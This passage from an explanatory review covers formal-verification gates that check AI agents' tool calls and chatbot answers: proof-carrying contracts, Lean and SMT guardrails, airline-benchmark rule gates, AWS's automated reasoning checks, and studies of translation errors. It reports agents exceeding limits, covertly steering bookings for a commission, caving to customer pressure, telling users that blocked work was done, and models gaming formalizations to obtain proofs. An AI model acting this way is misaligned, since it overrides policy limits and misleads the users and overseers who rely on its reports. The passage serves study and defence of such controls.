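The second condition is the main requirement, and the first closes a loophole that also appeared with contradictory premises. Without the first, if the model allowed no outcome for some call, the second condition would be true of that call because there would be nothing to check, and the agent could get approval for an action that the model doesn't cover.

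Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second night, at a hotel with a rating of 8, for at most m euros. The model of the booking tool allows two results for the running total. Either the request fails before the Airlock records anything, and the total stays at 900, or the Airlock records the booking, and the total becomes 900 + m. The first result is within the limit. The second is within it only if

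900 + m ≤ 2,000, so m ≤ 1,100.

A booking with a cap of 1,100 euros can therefore pass, but the Airlock refuses one with a cap of 1,150 even if the hotel would charge only 1,000, because the obligation covers every charge the cap permits.

The result also depends on the agent's view. If the contract hid the running total from the agent, the proof would have to cover every total the contract allows, including 2,000, so the agent could not book anything that costs money.

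In the example session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The price of 260 euros is within the budget, but the hotel has no rating. In one outcome of the tool model, the booking succeeds and the Belvedere joins the list of booked hotels even though it lacks a rating of at least 7, so the third clause is false. That makes the whole obligation false, so even a better prover couldn't prove it. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5.

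Later, the agent receives a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to a new address. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock rejects the call because the recipient isn't the consulate. The Airlock doesn't detect the commission or the trick. If the Belvedere had a rating of 8, the agent could have booked it for the commission and still supplied a valid proof.

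The world can change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the Airlock keeps running a control routine between calls. Each request specifies how many rounds of this routine the proof allows for, and expires if finding and checking the proof takes longer. The routine can also intervene. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a company that lets an agent run cloud computing jobs within a budget. The jobs take time to stop and cost money until they do, so the contract has to keep enough money in reserve to cover this.

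Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill stands at 80, and stopping the jobs takes up to five minutes. At 2 euros a minute, the reserve needed to cover those five minutes is 10 euros, and the total of 90 is within the budget. If the agent tried to start more jobs and raise the rate to 5 euros a minute, the reserve would have to be 25 euros. The total would then be 105, so no proof exists. Because the agent cannot act without a proof, the Airlock can always stop the jobs before the bill exceeds 100 euros.

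### What the guarantee depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that all the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, including while a call is running. They have also checked their results in Lean. The guarantee covers every agent and every sequence of requests, including an agent that attackers have taken over. It depends on assumptions about the tools, the host and the contract:

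- *Tools.* The models cover everything that can happen while a tool runs, and the records keep describing the world correctly.
- *Host.* The checker accepts only true statements, the Airlock runs as designed, and the agent has no other way to act on what the contract protects.
- *Contract.* It starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, the control routine keeps them true between calls, and the clauses are enough to protect what the parties care about.

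The budget shows how these work together. The Airlock enters each payment in a ledger before it instructs the payment provider. The provider must never charge more than the limit in the instruction. Actual charges then can't exceed the ledger total, which the proofs keep within 2,000 euros. If the Airlock recorded payments only after receiving receipts, the total would omit payments in progress, and the agent could commit the same money twice.

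Suppose the agent has found the family's card number in an old email and can reach a hotel's website by itself. It could spend 1,500 euros there without changing the ledger. All its earlier proofs would still be valid, but the ledger would no longer match what the family has spent. A more pessimistic tool model wouldn't solve the problem, because if it allowed for unlimited hidden spending at any time, no call could pass. The Airlock therefore runs the agent in a sandbox with no network connection, except to the company that runs its language model if the contract allows that. The company would see whatever the agent sends it, so the parties have to decide whether to allow this.

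Because the assumptions don't mention the agent's intentions, an organisation can examine the tools and the host once and then replace the agent without repeating the work. No one can prove some of the assumptions, though. A hotel may cancel a confirmed room, and whether the evidence for a recorded fact is good enough is a separate problem. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record each remaining assumption, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails.

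The guarantee also only rules out actions that break the clauses. An agent that finds no proofs breaks no clauses, but the family doesn't get a holiday, only its fee back. Clauses can also fail to serve their purpose, as with the flight and hotel on different dates.

Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of practical use, so their work does not show how often an agent would complete such a trip, how long it would take to find the proofs, or what the system would cost. They propose that a future test count rejected calls and completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejected every call would otherwise get a perfect score.

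### Three designs without a proof from the agent

Several other 2026 projects with similar names also require a formal check before an agent acts, but they divide the work differently.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called executable proof-constrained actions. The agent must express its intended action as logical constraints. An SMT solver, which can handle arithmetic, then tests the action against fixed safety rules, and the system blocks the action if it contradicts them. The agent supplies no proof, and Wu and colleagues object that proofs written by a model take extra computation and might not match the action that runs. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with the second objection by having the Airlock build the obligation from the call itself.

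Wu and colleagues treat the language model as the attacker. They assume it has access to all the rules and may split a forbidden transfer into harmless-looking parts or try to change the rules. They tested the method on multi-step bank transfers and on an attempt to take data out of a company. No attack succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate action, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In the data test, the agent stopped after 12 rounds and reported that it couldn't reach its goal. These results are encouraging, but two scenarios are too few to show how well the method would work on less tidy tasks.

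Their formal model gives each action exactly one result, so if all the relevant values are known, an action consistent with the rules also complies with them. In the travel contract, a call can have several results and the agent can't see everything, so consistency would be too weak a test. A booking might stay within the budget in one outcome and exceed it in another.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes a system for financial firms. Compliance officers write a policy in English, such as a ban on trades worth more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI system called Aristotle translates it into Lean in advance. When a trading agent tries to buy 50,000 shares, a separate program intercepts the order, looks up the available capital, and turns the order into a mathematical claim. Lean tries to prove the claim, and the order goes through only if it succeeds. If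 the firm has $100 million available and a share costs $250, the order is worth $12.5 million and the system blocks it.

The agent in this design sends an ordinary order and may not know that the order is being checked. Rashie sees the translation of the policy into Lean as the main weakness, because an attacker who can influence it can add a bad rule without breaking any logic. The case for speed is also weaker than it looks, because the figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions, not from tests on trades.

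Rashie also wants to translate failed proofs into plain language for customers, for example to tell an applicant that their debts are too high for a loan. That works if Lean has shown that the applicant exceeds a limit. If Lean only failed to find a proof, there may be no such fact to report, although the gate refuses in both cases.

Koomullil describes a runtime that receives actions in a fixed format, with conditions that must hold before and after each one. Lean checks these conditions, and the results for single steps combine into a certificate for the whole sequence. An audit rejects any certificate with unnamed assumptions, including Lean's marker for an unfinished proof.

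In the file-system test, the runtime blocked well under 95% of the unsafe actions, the target Koomullil had set beforehand. It didn't block any harmless deletions or overwrites. A developer can find the missing conditions in its log and add them, but only after seeing the attacks.

| Design | What the agent submits | Who builds the statement | Who settles it | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
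| Ciliberto and colleagues | A tool call and a proof | The Airlock, from the contract, the tool model and the view | The agent finds the proof and a checker confirms it | The checker, the Airlock, the tool models and the agent's isolation |
| Wu and colleagues | A formal description of the action | The agent describes the action and the system adds the safety rules | An SMT solver | The solver, the rules and the link between the description and the action |
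| Rashie | An ordinary tool call | A program that intercepts the call | Lean, which searches for a proof | Lean, the intercepting program and the translated policy |
| Koomullil | An action in a fixed format | The runtime, from the conditions for that type of action | Lean | Lean, the conditions and the named assumptions |

The agent has to supply a proof only in the first row. A solver is enough for many policies because it answers simple questions about amounts and permissions almost immediately. Requiring a proof from the agent makes more sense when a question is so hard that no program can reliably answer it by itself, or when the parties don't trust each other and both want to see why an action went ahead.

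### Rules that decide by themselves

Most existing gates need no proofs. A rule engine such as FORGE, the Datalog system that tracks what has influenced an agent's actions, checks each call against its rules. This is fast and never fails for lack of a proof. But someone first has to find rules that permit only safe calls, and such rules often forbid some safe calls too.

For the three hotel nights, a simple rule would be a limit of 600 euros a night. Three nights would then cost at most 1,800 euros, which is within the 2,000-euro budget. But the rule would also reject a plan with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which costs only 1,900. Under the contract, the agent could book those nights one at a time, because each booking keeps the total within the budget.

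Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given the tool models and the agent's view, any rule that admits only safe calls admits only calls whose obligation is true, so the obligation is the most permissive safe test. They also show that if no program can decide every obligation of a contract, every safe rule engine for that contract rejects at least one call whose obligation is true.

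This matters less for ordinary policies than it may seem. A rule engine can also add the new booking to the running total and compare the result with 2,000, and would then make the same budget decisions as the Airlock. The contract saves the work of finding that rule and showing that it is safe, which takes a minute for a budget but could be a serious project for a dozen interacting clauses.

The two methods can also work together. If someone has proved that a rule is safe, a program can turn each approval under that rule into a proof of the obligation. An agent could use the 600-euro rule for routine bookings and look for a special proof only for the 900-euro room.

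### A rule gate on airline tasks

There is some evidence on how a gate affects an agent's ordinary work, although it comes from a rule engine. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) used the airline tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings. The airline's policy document warns that the booking system doesn't enforce the cancellation rules, so the agent has to.

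A language model translated the policy into 16 rules for refusing changes. The gate checked each attempted change against these rules and the current database. If it refused a change, it returned the rule that applied and the reason to the agent. Zhang and colleagues also tried two weaker uses of the same rules. One showed the agent what the rules implied for the booking it was looking at. The other returned a warning the first time the agent attempted a forbidden change, but let the change through if the agent tried again.

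| Agent and use of the rules | Conversations with a wrongful change | Tasks completed | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, policy text only | 54% | 39% | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B, rules' implications shown | 38% | 52% | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B, warning it can override | 44% | 49% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, gate | 35% | 54% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, policy text only | 28.5% | 73% | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, gate | 26% | 75.5% | 0 |

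A change counts as wrongful if it isn't in the benchmark's reference solution. For the larger model, the gate reduced wrongful changes by 19 percentage points and increased completed tasks by 15. Both effects are statistically reliable, though the second could be anywhere from 4 to 26 points. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a booking that met none of the airline's conditions. The agent tried to cancel it, was refused, and then explained to the customer why it couldn't.

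The three uses of the rules differ too little in completed tasks to be ranked, but they differ more clearly in how many violations got through. When the agent could override warnings, it sometimes gave in to pressure. It cancelled one ineligible booking as a gesture of goodwill after the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation.

The gate made almost no difference to the smaller and newer model, because that model rarely attempted a change that broke a rule. Its mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed. The gate couldn't catch these mistakes, because the policy doesn't specify details such as which flight a customer wants. This also explains why 35% of the larger model's conversations still contained a wrong change even though none broke a rule.

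### Searching for proofs and blocking safe actions

Finding proofs is easier than it was for Necula in 1997. Lean can prove statements like 900 + m ≤ 2,000 automatically once it has a value for m, and AI systems can now find much harder proofs. Rashie notes that the AI system Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean could check. An agent can send its proof obligations to such a prover.

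Some obligations will remain difficult to prove, especially those that involve hidden information and many possible outcomes. A proof that takes an hour to find is useless for a hotel offer that expires in ten minutes. Ciliberto and colleagues hope to reduce the work with reusable modules. A payment module, for example, would come with a proven limit on what each payment can cost, which the agent could cite in every later proof. Someone would still have to write the tool models for each new service, which may well take more work than the proofs.

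The Airlock may refuse a safe action because the agent ran out of time or because the tool model allows for outcomes that would never have happened. Suppose the payment provider lets charges exceed their limit by 10%. The ledger then has to record 1.1 × m for each new booking, and with 900 euros committed, the highest possible cap falls from 1,100 to 1,000 euros. The Airlock would refuse a room at 1,050 euros even if the hotel charged exactly that. The ledger also never removes an entry, in case a late charge arrives. If the family cancels the 900-euro room free of charge, the agent still has only 1,100 euros to spend.

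Such caution is reasonable for payments, because the family can approve a larger budget if the agent gets stuck. It is harder to accept if delay is dangerous, as with the therapy assistant that had to call for help.

Rule engines can also block correct actions because their rules are wrong. The airline gate blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions. But when the same model translated the same policy again, using an earlier vocabulary for the rules, the new version blocked 10 of the 49. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to variation between translations. An airline that used such a gate without testing it on known good cases could turn away about a fifth of its legitimate requests.

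A gate can do more harm than good if it relies on an uncertain judgement. In PM-Bench, another benchmark, an agent goes through a simulated week and has to notice when each of its errands is due. Zhang and colleagues added a gate that blocked an errand unless a language model judged it due. With the smaller model, the gate blocked about 22 errands per run, 17 of which were due. The agent's score fell to 0.55, from 0.63 without any help.

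The agent also has to learn about a refusal before it replies to the user. In a simulated procurement project, the smaller model found out only in the next turn that the gate had refused an action. In 70 of 86 such cases, its reply read as if the work had been done. When the gate reported the refusal immediately, this happened in none of 89 cases.

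## Checking answers and reasons written in ordinary language

An agent that requests a refund or a hotel booking sends a tool call in a fixed format, which a gate can check directly, but a chatbot that answers customers' questions produces only sentences. If the shop's chatbot writes "Yes, you can return the software, because it's defective", no money moves yet, but the customer will rely on the answer and the shop may have to honour it. Before a program can check that sentence against the encoded rules, a language model has to translate it into logic. Every answer needs a new translation, so people can't review the translations in advance the way they can review the rules.

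Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describe and test it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, where they call it ARc. One part of ARc turns a policy document into encoded rules in advance, and the other tests each answer against those rules.

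### Building and vetting the policy model

The *policy model*, written M, consists of variables, each with an English description, and rules in the solver format SMT-LIB. ARc splits the document into passages, and a language model translates them one by one. If the output has an error such as bad syntax, the language model gets the error message and tries again. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so ARc then merges variables with similar meanings. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

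Few people could check that many rules by reading them, so ARc automatically checks for unused variables and contradictory rules. Readers who don't know SMT-LIB can view the rules as English sentences, which ARc builds from fixed templates so that no language model can distort them. AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, also describes a report that links each rule to the statements it came from.

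Users can also test M by writing an example question and answer with the verdict they expect. If the test fails, the fault may be in M or in the translation of the example. A solver can also generate cases directly from M. The verdict on such a case is certain to follow from M, so if an expert disagrees with it, the fault must be in M.

### From a sentence to premises and a conclusion

ARc turns each claim in an answer into premises P and a conclusion C, using the variables of M. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50 and the conclusion isEntryAllowed. When the chatbot answers a question, much of P usually comes from the question.

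Three language models translate the text separately, and a solver compares the results. The agreement score of a pair (P, C) is the share of the three translations T that meet two conditions, where ⊨ means "entails":

- T ⊨ (P → C), so anyone who accepts T must also accept that P leads to C;
- T ⊭ ¬P, so T does not rule P out. Without this condition, a translation under which P could never be true would count as agreement.

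The translations can differ. Suppose two models translate the shop's answer as "if Defective, then Permitted", and the third translates it as "if Defective and Opened, then Permitted". All three translations entail the third model's narrower claim, so it scores 3/3. Only the first two entail the broader claim, so it scores 2/3. By default, ARc requires a score of 3/3 and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous. This requirement catches occasional slips, but not a misreading that all three models share.

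For each claim that passes, a solver determines how P and C relate to M:

| Verdict | Condition | Example, for the claim that the shop permits a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The order is 17 days old and opened, and M still contains the shop's contradictory first version of the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The order is 45 days old |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The order is 17 days old, opened and defective |
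| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | The order is 17 days old and opened, and the answer leaves out whether the software is defective |

ARc tests for "impossible" first because contradictory premises entail everything, so a claim with such premises would otherwise count as both valid and invalid. ARc has three other outcomes, for text that is too long, text that M has no variables for, and ambiguous translations.

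With each verdict of "valid", "invalid" or "impossible", ARc includes the rules that produced it, so another theorem prover can confirm the result. For "satisfiable", it returns one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

### Thirty-five cents short

An and colleagues illustrate the process with a park's admission policy:

- Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that.
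- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a flat processing fee of $10.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission fee with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. All three translations agree. P states that the visitor is a senior with $35.40 and that it is low season. C is "not isEntryAllowed".

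| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($9 on credits, $23.125 in cash) |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the discount is smaller, but the visitor pays $15 of the fee for only $9 and gets in with six cents left. The solver returns this case as a counterexample. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both considered the credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without working out the cost.

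ARc returns "satisfiable" rather than "invalid" because P does not state whether the visitor buys credits, and the logic treats that choice like any other unknown fact. A ticket clerk would call the answer wrong, since the visitor is free to buy them.

The counterexample also depends on what "final expense" means, which only the park can settle. M applies the tax to what the visitor actually spends. If the park taxed the full $38.125 instead, the total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot would be right.

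### How many wrong answers get through

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 are valid and 186 are not. They started from the existing ConditionalQA dataset and created wrong answers by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. They ran every case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models beforehand.

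| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Recall | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ARc, a single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
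| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses logic | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

The *soundness rate* is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, here 1 − 10/1,689. *Recall* is the share of truly valid cases that the system approves, here 169/1,131. *Precision* is the share of approvals that are correct, here 169/179, or 94.4%.

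A system that approves nothing has a soundness rate of 100%, and one that approves everything would score 67% on this test because two thirds of the answers are valid. A system that approved 30 answers at random would match ARc's 99.4%, since about ten would be wrong, but its recall would be below 2%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the soundness rate, and they report recall alongside it.

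They prefer it to precision because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day, want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. But someone who has just received an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. On this test, 5.6% of approved answers were wrong, or one in 18.

The share of approvals that are wrong could be much lower in practice, because a third of the test answers are wrong by design. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time and ARc made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. But An and colleagues list as a limitation that real mistakes may be harder to spot than mechanically altered answers.

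Requiring three translations to agree cuts ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also loses almost half of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The single judge with extended thinking approved 453 more valid answers than ARc did and 39 more wrong ones, so ARc is the better choice only if a wrong approval is more than about 12 times as harmful as withholding a correct answer. That may well be true for a lender, but might not be for a shop answering questions about returns. The ratio is uncertain because the repeated runs are not independent, and ARc's ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four questions.

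AWS's advertising suggests higher accuracy than this evaluation found. In August 2025, the AWS News Blog announced the product as a way to "deliver up to 99% verification accuracy". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), another AWS announcement, promises up to 99% accuracy "in detecting correct responses". Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, which was 42.4% in this evaluation. ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses. A buyer is unlikely to guess from the word "accuracy" that the measure exceeding 99% is the soundness rate.

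### What vetting and revision add

In a smaller study, people spent several hours correcting the policy model for Ryanair's refund rules. An and colleagues then compared the original and corrected versions on 62 tests, which came from the policy's own text, a language model and three people. Recall rose from 25% (11 of the 44 valid statements) to 45.5% (20 of 44). Wrong approvals fell from two to none, so the soundness rate rose from 96.8% to 100%.

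Some of the gain may not carry over to new questions, because only about a third of the tests were new to the people who corrected the model. Only 18 of the test statements should not pass, so a system that wrongly approves 15% of such statements could still make no errors on them. The improvement in recall is more convincing.

One error that the vetting uncovered was much like the clash between the shop's first two rules. Ryanair's policy first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into plain implications, so ARc classified the case of a passenger who was denied boarding as impossible. It returned the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewers what to repair. Other problems were in the policy itself. For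 example, it allows a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it.

ARc's feedback can also go back to the chatbot. If the shop's chatbot writes "You can return opened software within 30 days", ARc can return a scenario in which the software works and the customer gets no refund. The chatbot can then add "if it is defective". An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses, and the share of answers that ARc found valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Within five rounds, 83% of the answers first judged invalid and 69% of those first judged satisfiable became valid, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of those judged impossible did. An ambiguous translation often means that variables in M are missing or overlap, which rewording the answer can't fix.

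ARc also judged these revised answers, so the increase could partly come from answers that suit the checker better without being more correct. A separate test on 14 ConditionalQA questions that human annotators considered unanswerable from the document eases this concern somewhat. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved an answer to only one of them, while the three-model judge approved answers to nine and three other methods approved answers to all 14. On the full set of test questions, where nobody had vetted the policies, revision raised ARc's approval rate only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

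An and colleagues use these results to defend ARc's low recall. They count an answer that ARc doesn't approve as a deferral, not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or a member of staff can take over. They argue that a wrong approval, such as telling thousands of borrowers that they qualify for 0% interest, does real harm. This argument is good if a bank has enough staff to handle the deferrals. But at 14.9% recall, staff would have to handle about six of every seven correct answers, and people who see mostly correct answers may start approving them without much thought. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. With vetting and revision, the approach looks practical for some uses, but much of the work is preparation.

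AWS also warns that "valid" covers only what M's variables can express. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If M has a variable for the note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block an answer.

In December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to what AI agents may do. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that companies write their rules in plain language, and that the service checks those rules for gaps and conflicts and turns them into enforceable limits. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) gives the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, for which Greenlight proposed a rule that no passenger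 be left stranded and proved that the rule holds. How well that proof protects passengers depends on how the encoded rule defines "stranded".

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

ARc does not check the reasoning that led a chatbot to its answer. Language models often write out a chain of steps before they answer, and a chain with a false step can still end in the right place. VeriCoT, a method that Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) present in *VERICOT*, checks every step. It has no policy model to start from, so it collects premises as it goes. For each step, it does the following:

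1. A language model translates the step into logic and adds new vocabulary if necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step *untranslatable*.
2. A solver compares the step with everything established so far. If they conflict, the step is a *contradiction*. If the established statements entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it.
3. If neither is the case, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with what it has established. If the remaining ones still don't entail the step, the step is *ungrounded*.

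In one example, a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the model's reasoning | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | Common sense: a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth |
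| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | The document, whose rule covers everyone under 21 |
| Charlie qualifies. | The steps above |

If the model had written "at most 15" in the second step, the final answer would still be right. Feng and colleagues expect VeriCoT to report a contradiction. But the premise about ages sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with being 15, so the solver would need the further premise that Charlie is at least 17 to find a contradiction. Without it, the step should count as ungrounded. VeriCoT would flag the step either way, but the feedback to the model would be different.

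Finding premises is the weakest part of the method, because a language model that has to find support for a step may invent it. VeriCoT can therefore use a second language model to check whether each premise comes from the document or is acceptable as common sense. The second model accepted 87% to 96% of the premises from documents and 84% to 93% of those from common sense. It can make mistakes too, but the reader also gets a list of the assumptions behind the answer and can reject any that look wrong.

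Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Correct answers among those that pass | Correct answers overall | Chains that pass after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 60.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 33.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 25.2% |

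On ProofWriter, where the texts are already close to logic, an answer is much more likely to be correct if its reasoning chain passes the check. On biomedical questions, passing raises the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points, and three quarters of the chains fail. Most failures are due to ungrounded steps. Some simpler methods were more precise on ProofWriter and the tax questions, but they passed far fewer chains.

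Revision made many more chains pass but hardly changed how often the answers were right. The share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by about one point on the other two datasets. The model mostly got better at stating reasons that VeriCoT could check. This helps people who review the reasons, but it does not show that those reasons produced the answer.

The same signal can help with training. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 1,200 of the larger model's chains. On ProofWriter, the smaller model answered 51.1% of questions correctly after training on chains that had passed, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen ones. On BioASQ, the difference was about one percentage point.

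### Forty-three food benefit cases

Public authorities also give reasons in ordinary language. In April 2019, Los Angeles County notified a woman that it was ending her food benefits because she had not completed a half-yearly report. She appealed, and at a hearing in May 2020 the county conceded that she had sent it in on time. Sunny (2025) reproduces the decision in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, a master's thesis that tests whether the reasons in such notices agree with the eligibility rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme.

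Sunny used a language model to translate parts of the state's manual into encoded rules. For each case, the system translates the notice in the same way, retrieves the rules on the topics it mentions, and adds the facts of the case. A solver then checks whether all of these can be true together. If they can't, it returns the rules involved in the conflict.

This is a weaker test than ARc's test for "valid", because a reason only has to be *consistent* with the rules and facts. If the case record leaves out a household's income, a notice that the income is too high can pass because it contradicts nothing. ARc would label such a claim "satisfiable" and not approve it. Checking for consistency is a reasonable way to look for clear legal errors in notices, but a notice that passes may still fail to justify cutting someone's benefits.

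The evaluation used 43 appeal cases about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The system agreed with the judge's decision in 42 of them (97.7%), and the one error was in a student case. Always giving the more common verdict would have been right in only 24 cases. But with so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be a little under 90%, and Sunny chose cases on topics that the encoded rules cover.

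It is also hard to tell exactly what the 42 agreements measure. In two of the thesis's examples, the applicant's income is above the limit and the notice gives that as a reason. The solver accepts the explanation in one example but rejects it in the other as legally insufficient. The rejection would make sense if the solver were testing whether the applicant is eligible, but that is a different question from whether the notice is lawful.

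Some of the encoded rules would conflict in a larger system. One makes applicants eligible if they live in the county where they apply, even though they must also meet the income limit. Another makes applicants ineligible if their income is too high. The two rules contradict each other for every resident with a high income. The appendix has a better version of the residency rule, which only makes people ineligible if they apply in the wrong county. The system may avoid some of these conflicts because it retrieves only the rules relevant to each notice, but they would still occur when a notice mentions both income and residency.

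The system was less reliable at identifying the rule that a decision had violated. Sunny measures this with a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and the scores range from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The system often found a closely related provision instead of the one in the case record. A caseworker could probably find the right provision from there, but a claimant who copied the wrong one into an appeal would give the county an easy point to dispute.

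## Whether the formal version means what the text means

A solver or a checker compares formal statements with one another, never with the sentences in the shop's manual. Suppose a language model translates the returns policy and loses the "not" in "opened and not defective":

- Barred if and only if Opened and Defective.
- Permitted if and only if Days ≤ 30 and not Barred.

A customer who has used working software for 17 days now gets a refund, and a customer whose copy is defective does not. Both decisions have valid proofs, so a checker that accepts them is working correctly.

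Mathematicians have the same problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in the proof language Lean. The model instead returns a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirms the theorem even though the user's argument is wrong.

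Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not confirm the written lemma, not that the lemma is false.

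An agent's reason can go wrong in the same way. The agent might write to a customer that a refund is due because the package was sealed, while the model that translates this reason uses the order record and proves that the refund is due because the item was defective. The shop pays the right amount, but the agent has given the customer a false reason in writing.

### Four kinds of error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort translation errors into four groups, which the refund rules can illustrate.

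| Error | Refund example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Opened and not defective" becomes "Opened and Defective" | Working software gets refunds and defective software does not |
| Invented premise | The record is silent about the software's condition, and the translation adds Defective | Opened software gets a refund without evidence of a fault |
| Omitted premise | The 30-day limit never reaches the formal version | A refund goes out on day 45 |
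| Induced contradiction | "I bought it sealed and opened it yesterday" becomes both Opened and not Opened | Every action has a proof |

A satisfiability test finds the contradiction. If the shop has fixed its rules and facts in advance, a checker also rejects the invented premise, because it looks up every premise. Neither test finds a mistranslated or missing rule.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, show that consistency is weak evidence of a correct translation. They took 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and planted a fault in one at a time. One fault reversed what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. All 64 altered sets were still consistent. Hall and Eiers detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each altered formula with the original formula, which someone checking a first translation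 doesn't have.

### Whether models bend a translation to get a proof

A model that both translates a problem and proves the result could make the proof easier by translating badly. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*, which they define as translation errors that allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on what the model intended.

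Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had to solve 303 short logic problems. Each problem has a few premises in English and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the premises prove the conclusion, refute it or leave it open. The model writes the premises and conclusion in Lean and tries to prove either the conclusion or its negation.

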